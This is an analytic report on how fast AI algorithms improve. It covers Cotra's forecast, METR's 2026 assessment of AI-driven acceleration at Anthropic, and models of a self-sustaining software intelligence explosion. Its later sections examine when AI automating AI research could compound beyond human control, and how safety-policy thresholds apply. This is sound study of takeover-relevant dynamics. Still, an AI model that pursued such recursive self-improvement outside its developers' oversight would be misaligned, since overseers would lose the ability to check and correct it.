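With the limit in place, correcting the rate barely changes the forecast date. Progress of 3x a year uses up all three orders of magnitude by 2026, and further gains in the forecast then come only from more compute. The sharp cut-off exaggerates this, because a faster rate would make more difference if the gains levelled off gradually. Still, the assumptions about algorithmic progress explain the late date only if they include the limit as well as the halving time. The last column also suggests that using the measured trend without a discount would have recovered only three of the eight years.

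### Cotra's revisions and another explanation

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Some of her revisions concerned hardware. A newer chip than the one in her report gave two to three times as much computing power per dollar. Large companies also paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and they used about half of their chips' capacity, not the third she had assumed. Together these corrections increase the compute a dollar buys by a factor of 6 to 14. She also became slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, because a market downturn had hit technology companies (Hadshar quotes both changes).

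In an earlier reply to comments on the draft report, she accepted the criticism that the model should treat the rate of algorithmic progress as uncertain, with a wide range, and called this one of the most important directions for further work. Each anchor's published halving time is a single number. A wide range would have given some weight from the start to progress of 3x a year.

A reader of the retrospective suggested, less charitably, in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that social pressure may have settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. If so, a faster algorithmic rate would only have led her to adjust something else until the date looked reasonable. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in the algorithmic rate. The reader added that Cotra attributed these changes mostly to further thought and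 conversation, not to events.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose another rate because only one suitable study existed, and that rounding its result up instead of down would still have given a date that was far too late. The evidence she had supports him on the rate, since neither linear programming nor Grace's study suggested a rate near 3x. But the reader is right that changing other parts of the model could have produced an earlier date, as Cotra's own revisions did. Neither point is evidence of her motives.

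### How much one forecast can show

Cotra defined incremental progress as better architectures and learning algorithms, whereas the later rates also include better data. One rough breakdown mentioned earlier leaves less than 1.3x a year for algorithms alone, which is about what she assumed. This supports her estimate for algorithms, but it doesn't make her forecast more accurate, because better data reduces the compute requirement too.

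The evidence that Cotra's forecast was too slow is stronger than the evidence for how far off it was. Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time in language models, and even 22 months is slightly shorter than the shortest halving time she assumed. A simpler comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter also suggests her forecast was too slow. The recent model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with about the same training compute, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. The main exception is Whitfill's correction for differences between laboratories, which in its most extreme form would reduce the measured rate to 1.12x a year, slower than Cotra assumed.

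If efficiency improved 10x a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by changes in the models' design, even after allowing for better data and gains that depend on scale.

None of this tests Cotra's main reason for the discount, because nobody can measure how fast the compute needed to train a system is falling when that system doesn't exist. Today's benchmarks cover far more than image recognition, which weakens that reason, but developers also train models to do well on them.

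Cotra's forecast date can't be checked yet, because there is no agreement that transformative AI has arrived. Her model gave an 8% probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030 and 46% by 2050, so an arrival this decade would be surprising but would not contradict it. Astral Codex Ten judges her date against current opinion, which ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This comparison is partly circular, because many of the newer forecasts use the faster algorithmic rates. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method was never suited to predicting a single year.

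The tournament's participants started from the same data as Cotra, so the tournament isn't a second, independent test of whether forecasters should discount a measured trend. A better test would compare forecasters who discounted different trends, including some that later sped up and some that slowed down.

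## What did the two sources show inside AI companies in 2026?

In autumn 2026, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, while employees using the company's best model said AI made them about twelve times as productive. Both figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. They differ mainly because the benchmark figure describes a company's models, while the productivity figure describes one person's work. On simple assumptions, the benchmark figure implies that Anthropic's algorithms were improving almost three times as fast as before, though neither figure is itself a rate of algorithmic progress.

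### What METR could see

METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

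The evaluators saw much more than outsiders usually do. A list quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys by team, code counts and spending on AI agents. It also includes past figures for algorithmic efficiency, which are close to the quantity forecasters want. However, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information.

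In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The public version relies mainly on Anthropic's capability index.

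METR's overall conclusion is therefore both an expert judgement and a benchmark estimate. Readers can examine part of the benchmark evidence but have to trust METR about the rest, which METR accepts is more trust than is ideal. Seeing all the evidence might not settle the question, because METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

### The benchmark result

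Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a summary by hugobowne, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own tests. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch AI's index.

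The mix of tasks probably differs too. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he couldn't get a clear explanation of why the two indices diverge. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's.

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

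That wider range is more realistic than the 95% interval, because the result depends on choices the interval doesn't cover. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, so 1.9x is probably too high, or other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, so 1.4x is probably too low.

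The estimate has risen as newer models have entered the data. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, as thezvi recalls, and the report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not yet released. METR calls three of these Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

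The unreleased models score too high for Anthropic to have only made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. The public models alone would fit that explanation, and Anthropic itself reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was on the trend from before Mythos Preview.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination of the two accounts, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the points quite well. This is an informal reading of a chart with few points, not a statistical test. The distinction between a one-off jump and faster growth matters for a forecast because only faster growth keeps adding extra capability every year.

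The people who made the estimate had not expected it. METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute, so some other input would have to grow a great deal. thezvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. The evaluators' surprise makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for, though it doesn't make the estimate right. It is also another case of well-informed people underestimating AI progress.

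### What 1.9x implies about algorithms

The 1.9x figure is a ratio of two speeds. It doesn't mean that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 1.9 each year. That rate of decline would be slower than most measured trends.

To say anything about algorithms, we have to remove the contribution of compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose, then, that compute contributes exactly as much as before. Call the earlier growth in capability 1, and let s be the share of it that came from algorithms, including better data and post-training. Compute supplied the remaining 1 − s and still does. Total growth is now 1.9, so algorithms must supply 1.9 − (1 − s), or 0.9 + s. Their contribution has sped up by a factor of:

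(0.9 + s) / s

If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, this is 1.4/0.5, or 2.8x. The calculation is arithmetic rather than one of METR's findings, and it assumes that the contributions of compute and algorithms add. The table gives the result for other shares and for both ends of METR's range.

| Algorithms' share of earlier growth | Overall speed-up of 1.3x | Overall speed-up of 1.9x | Overall speed-up of 3x |
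|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.9x | 3.7x | 7.0x |
| One half | 1.6x | 2.8x | 5.0x |
| Two thirds | 1.5x | 2.4x | 4.0x |

The speed-up for algorithms is always larger than the overall speed-up, and the difference grows the less algorithms used to contribute. Ho, Denain and colleagues attributed 0.297 of the 0.55 units of yearly growth on their scale to algorithms, or 54%. With that share, an overall speed-up of 1.9x means algorithms sped up 2.7x. But their figures describe the whole industry, so Anthropic's share could be different.

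The yearly efficiency factor implied by a 1.9x overall speed-up depends on the earlier growth rates. If training compute grew 4x a year and algorithms improved 3x a year, or 0.60 and 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM), effective compute grew by 1.08 OOM a year. A 1.9x speed-up raises that to 2.05 OOM. With compute growth unchanged at 0.60 OOM, algorithms account for the remaining 1.45 OOM, or about 28x a year. An overall speed-up of 1.3x would give about 6x a year, and one of 3x would give more than 400x.

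The last figure is hard to believe, which suggests that the top of METR's range is too high or that the assumptions fail there. One weak assumption is that each tenfold increase in compute still raises the index by the same amount. METR's finding about compute rules out faster growth in the amount of compute, but new methods could make each tenfold increase raise the index by more. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth and the effect of each tenfold increase then doubled, compute alone would supply 1.0 of the 1.9. Algorithms would have to supply 0.9 instead of 1.4, a speed-up of 1.8x instead of 2.8x. The new methods would still be responsible for the larger effect of compute, but the gain would depend on scale, so no single yearly factor would describe it.

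Even the low end of this calculation, 6x a year, is twice the 3x assumed for earlier years. A forecaster who still uses 3x for 2026 is therefore assuming either that the benchmark result is wrong or that Anthropic is unusual.

### What the staff reported

The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic employees. It is the average answer among those using the company's most capable internal model, who compared their productivity with what it would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

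METR gave these hasty answers little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's formula, described earlier, partly corrects for this. It converts a twelvefold speed-up of researchers into algorithmic progress 3.9 times as fast and overall progress about 2.9 times as fast. With the earlier sixfold answer, overall progress is 2.1 times as fast.

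The polls conflict with the benchmark result less than 12x and 1.9x suggest, but the conversion is too uncertain for them to confirm it. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those a twelvefold speed-up could mean overall progress 1.7 to 4.1 times as fast. Even perfectly accurate poll answers would therefore be a poor way to choose between the values in METR's range. METR describes the interviews and surveys only as consistent with a doubling.

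Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast used a slow rate of algorithmic progress, made the conversion in the other direction. She now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling in overall progress and works back to the speed of researchers in three steps:

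1. Training compute supplies part of the progress and has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, she uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute are about equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4x to 9x.
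3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes more and more help from AI, and after several months the necessary speed-up may be around 10x.

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the poll results, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible. The agreement is interesting because the two figures have different origins, but each step of the calculation is uncertain enough to change the answer. Under Redwood Research's formula, which has no third step, researchers would have to be only about 4.7 times as fast for an overall speed-up of 1.9x.

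Cotra's tenfold figure and the polls' twelvefold figure may not measure the same thing either. Cotra's figure means researchers get ten days of thinking, reading, writing and everything else for every calendar day. An employee answering a quick poll may instead have compared how long a typical task takes with and without AI.

### Counting code

Records of merged code measure output independently of people's impressions of their own speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write.

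METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold increase means for research as a whole. He assumed that code was still as good and as concise as before 2025, then applied standard economic models of how people combine different kinds of work. In all of his models, coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast.

Eight times as much code could mean only about twice as much research. Suppose research output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), and other work stays the same. Eight times the code then doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the new lines were padding, useful code would increase only fourfold, and output would be about 1.6 times as high.

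The argument therefore depends on the assumption about quality, which is probably its weakest part. A person who writes code by hand has a reason to keep it short, but producing more lines with AI takes almost no effort. Kwa says that the conclusion is his own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

His lower bound is also modest. Under Redwood Research's formula, a twofold speed-up of researchers makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range. The note makes it harder to argue that progress hasn't accelerated at all, but it isn't evidence for 1.9x over 1.3x.

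### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large role when it began in late 2025. On the benchmark estimate, Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and doesn't yet do much of it alone.

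Cotra points out that METR's reasons for this attribution were redacted, and the public data allow another explanation, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in Epoch AI's public index. Because each company has sped up once, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same improvement in reasoning training, arriving a year or so later.

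Epoch AI's measurements support the first half of this account. The top score among public models on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. In a second analysis, Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 90% in the index in April 2024 and by 40% in METR's time horizon in October 2024. In a third, it found a clear acceleration in several of the four capability measures it examined at around the time reasoning models appeared.

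The public frontier has followed a straight line since 2024, which is evidence against a large industry-wide speed-up from AI assistance beginning in late 2025. Such a speed-up should have bent the line upwards a second time. The line is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because OpenAI's models set the frontier for much of the period while Anthropic was catching up. A company behind the leader can progress faster than the frontier for a while by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. The public index also leaves out unreleased models and may include less of the coding on which Anthropic has improved most.

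Nostalgebraist and METR partly agree. METR warns that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

The dispute affects how far anyone can extend the estimate, but not how fast Anthropic's algorithms improved, since better reasoning training is also algorithmic progress. A delayed benefit from reasoning training would raise the growth rate only once, while help from AI could continue to grow as the models improve. Now that Anthropic has caught up with the frontier, a further acceleration would be hard to explain by its late adoption of methods OpenAI used in 2024.

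### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Some critics doubt that benchmark scores show how useful AI is in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so their problems tend to be much neater than real work. He finds that the tasks models can complete in actual use are much shorter than the benchmark charts suggest.

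A constant gap of this kind would not affect METR's result, because real ability would still have grown 1.9 times as fast. But Naam also claims that the gap is widening. At OpenAI, the length of internal tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would have predicted. If Anthropic's experience was similar, the benchmark figure overstates the acceleration in useful ability.

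Anthropic has not released the same kind of detail as OpenAI, so Naam uses little or no Anthropic data and outsiders cannot easily check the company's claims. The OpenAI data cover only four months, a short period for estimating a trend, and the result may depend on which tasks people give the models. Employees tend to assign harder and less clearly defined work as models improve, which can keep success rates down even when ability is rising quickly. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028.

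METR shares part of Naam's concern. It limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and it lists the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers as a reason the estimate may be too high. Epoch AI says of its own tests for acceleration that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

The estimate may also be too low. METR notes that growth on the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. A single slope fitted to the whole year since October 2025 would average over such a rise. METR therefore leaves open whether the benchmark overstates or understates the acceleration, and the companies hold the data that might settle the question.

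### Estimates close to a threshold

The small difference between 1.9x and 2x matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

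In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold, but the private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

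METR said that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development at Anthropic, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

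Whether the acceleration meets the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent growth with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once sustained progress 20% faster than that average, a speed-up of 1.9x over the average would be only about 1.6x over the fastest rate, which would fall short of the threshold.

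Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the threshold.

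## What does the choice do to forecasts of AI speeding up its own development?

The faster algorithms have improved, the more likely it seems that AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress without extra compute. In the simplest model, raising the estimated rate of improvement from 3x to 10x a year roughly doubles the number that determines whether this acceleration happens. But some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than research, and correcting for that lowers the same number. The two changes cancel out if slightly over half of the progress came from larger runs.

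### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do all the work of improving AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work.

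Eth and Davidson's example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means that efficiency becomes infinite. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, though possibly only after enormous gains.

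The returns parameter, r, describes the balance between these two effects. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if r is above 1, so growth can sustain itself without more compute, and more time if r is below 1. In the two examples, r is about 0.63 and 1.7.

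Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, efficiency grows about 30-fold in under a year.

### From a yearly rate to r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all the research, so estimates of r come from the record of human research. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily:

r = ln(yearly factor for efficiency) / ln(yearly factor for research effort)

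Suppose research effort grows 4x a year. The table shows what four of the estimates discussed earlier would then imply.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.54 | 83% longer |
| 3x (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded) | 0.79 | 20% longer |
| 6x (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 1.29 | 15% shorter |
| 10x (Anson Ho's guess) | 1.66 | 24% shorter |

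Moving from 3x to 10x raises r from 0.79 to 1.66, which takes it above 1. If the first doubling takes a month, then at r = 0.79 the first six doublings take almost ten months and the seventh takes another three. At r = 1.66, an unlimited number of doublings occur in the model in just over four months.

This change multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, no matter how fast research effort grows. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the increase "several-fold", which overstates it.

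The growth rates of efficiency and research effort have to come from the same period. Ho notes that progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training. If it did, combining his 10x with the slower growth of research effort in earlier years would make r too high. Similarly, Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration would imply a higher r only if the company's research inputs had not also sped up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports an objection that the company's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

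### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates of r for several fields and add a rough one of their own for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
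| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, which misses changes in their ability. The last figure, which is the weakest, is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

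Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgement. They think post-training and faster ways of running models might double r, and that new capabilities, which efficiency measurements partly miss, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while compute was growing, which let researchers run more and larger experiments.

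Each of these adjustments is about as large as the effect of moving from 3x to 10x a year, and they overlap with that move. Ho's 10x estimate already includes post-training, so a forecaster who uses that estimate and then doubles r for post-training counts the same gains twice.

The final range includes values above and below 1, so the analysis suggests only that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible. Eth and Davidson argue that a fixed supply of chips would not necessarily prevent one. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Researchers could also do more work on prompts and the software around a model, since this requires few large training runs.

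The time needed to train each new model is another obstacle. Eth and Davidson think it would delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives far more weight to the time each round of the loop takes. It argues that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at any fixed date. An r above 1 could therefore mean continued acceleration without the toy model's sudden explosion.

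### Progress that came from larger training runs

Ho's other correction lowers r. In the models he has seen, efficiency gains come from research effort alone or from research effort and the compute used for experiments, but not from larger final training runs. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, as the earlier evidence suggests, some of the measured progress would have happened without new research.

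Let s be the share of measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, that came from larger training runs. A simple correction multiplies r by (1 − s). With research effort again growing 4x a year, the results are:

| Share of progress from larger runs | r at 3x a year | r at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 1.66 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.33 |

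For a forecaster who started with 3x and no allowance for scale, the two corrections together would leave r unchanged if s were 52%. They would raise r if s were smaller and lower it if s were larger.

Nobody has measured s well. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain in their study to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. But researchers had to discover both changes, and the transformer saved compute even in small runs, so the share due to scale must be below 88%. Their study also leaves out post-training, where gains may depend less on the size of the original training run.

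Ho therefore finds the net effect unclear. Automated researchers might improve models mainly by building better practice tasks for them, or they might find methods that work much better at a fixed scale. He suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He now thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the question, but he still puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a single year at roughly 15%.

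In an extreme case, a compute limit could stop the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but these would add nothing to capability until compute grew.

### When AI does only part of the research

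Eth and Davidson's threshold of r = 1 applies once AI has replaced human researchers, so that doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a condition that also covers partial automation. Progress can sustain itself if:

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

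They assume that efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year, which makes r equal to 1. For the last term, they measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each extra ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

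The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI tools helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

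Their conclusion depends on the 3x rate, although they also list Ho's 10x among the estimates. The next table repeats their calculation with other rates, keeping growth in research effort at 3x a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated 9% is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration at 10x a year, but not at about 7x. Two forecasters with the same evidence about AI's usefulness could therefore disagree about whether that acceleration has already begun, just because one uses a measured trend from 2012 to 2023 and the other uses a recent expert guess.

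The 9% is at least as uncertain as the rate. It relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. If the gain were only twofold, each point would add 4%, which is too little at every rate in the table. But the 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 17%, which is enough even at 3x a year.

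Research effort may also be growing faster than 3x now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers r unless efficiency also grows faster.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and said it was meant as a first draft. They also said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The note appeared in July, before the 15 September 2026 version of the paper, which is the source of the figures above.

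Naam is more sceptical, estimating in a September 2026 guest post for the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That means it has roughly 10% to 20% of the strength it needs, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply about 56%. Both conclude that the loop is too weak, but on Naam's figures, raising the efficiency rate from 3x to 10x would not reverse that conclusion.

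He points to how little research AI completes alone. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86% of internal tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. These figures are good evidence against full automation today but weaker evidence about how strong the feedback loop is, since AI that needs supervision can still make researchers much faster.

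Running more copies of a model may not help much either. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this view, in which agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, then stalled after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run.

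Naam says he could be wrong and that new data should change the estimate. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published after METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, restates Naam's arguments and mentions no revision. It also describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even in Eth and Davidson's faster example, each doubling took more papers than the last.

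### Questions that only forecasters could answer

No historical trend covers a period in which AI did most AI research, so some inputs have to come from people's judgement. In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the probability of a threefold acceleration. This would mean that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

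The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up sharply, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

Participants then revised these forecasts on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so most of the disagreement disappeared. This suggests that the groups disagreed more about whether AI would become that capable than about what would follow. Good results on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, made less difference because many participants already expected them by 2027.

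The faster algorithms improved in the past, the faster they would have to improve to meet the question's threshold. Suppose training compute grew 4x a year from 2018 to 2024 and continues at that pace. If algorithms improved 3x a year over that period, a threefold acceleration would require them to improve by more than 400x a year. If they improved 10x a year, the required rate would be about 16,000x a year. Two participants who expected the same future progress could therefore give different probabilities because they disagreed about the past rate.

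The median comes from eight answers, so one person changing their mind can move it. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR doesn't consider the group representative of AI specialists and describes the results as merely suggestive.

In another 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). This result is much more striking, but the question was vaguer, since someone could agree whether they put the chance at 20% or 90%.

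The AI Futures Project, whose model also includes AI speeding up research, has relied on both kinds of evidence. It cites measured growth in compute and algorithms as a reason to bring forward the date in Davidson's earlier model. But no trend could show how much AI assistance was already speeding up algorithmic progress in late 2024, so *AI 2027* based its estimate on the small survey of company researchers described earlier and on its forecasters' judgement.

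## How can expert judgement and benchmark trends be combined?

A forecaster can combine a measured trend and a set of expert forecasts into one probability distribution for the rate of algorithmic progress. The result depends heavily on the method. One standard method gives about 1.4x a year and another gives 1.9x when applied to the same two published ranges. The first method also assigns almost no probability to progress as fast as the measured trend.

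Most research on combining forecasts concerns panels of experts. But Clemen and Winkler (2007) point out in *Aggregating probability distributions* that the information may also come from forecasting techniques or scientific models. A forecaster can therefore treat a trend as one more forecast to combine with those of the experts.

### A procedure

1. Decide which rate the forecast needs: catch-up or frontier, and with or without better data and post-training. If an estimate leaves out post-training, add an allowance for it before averaging. Otherwise the omission counts as evidence that post-training contributes little.
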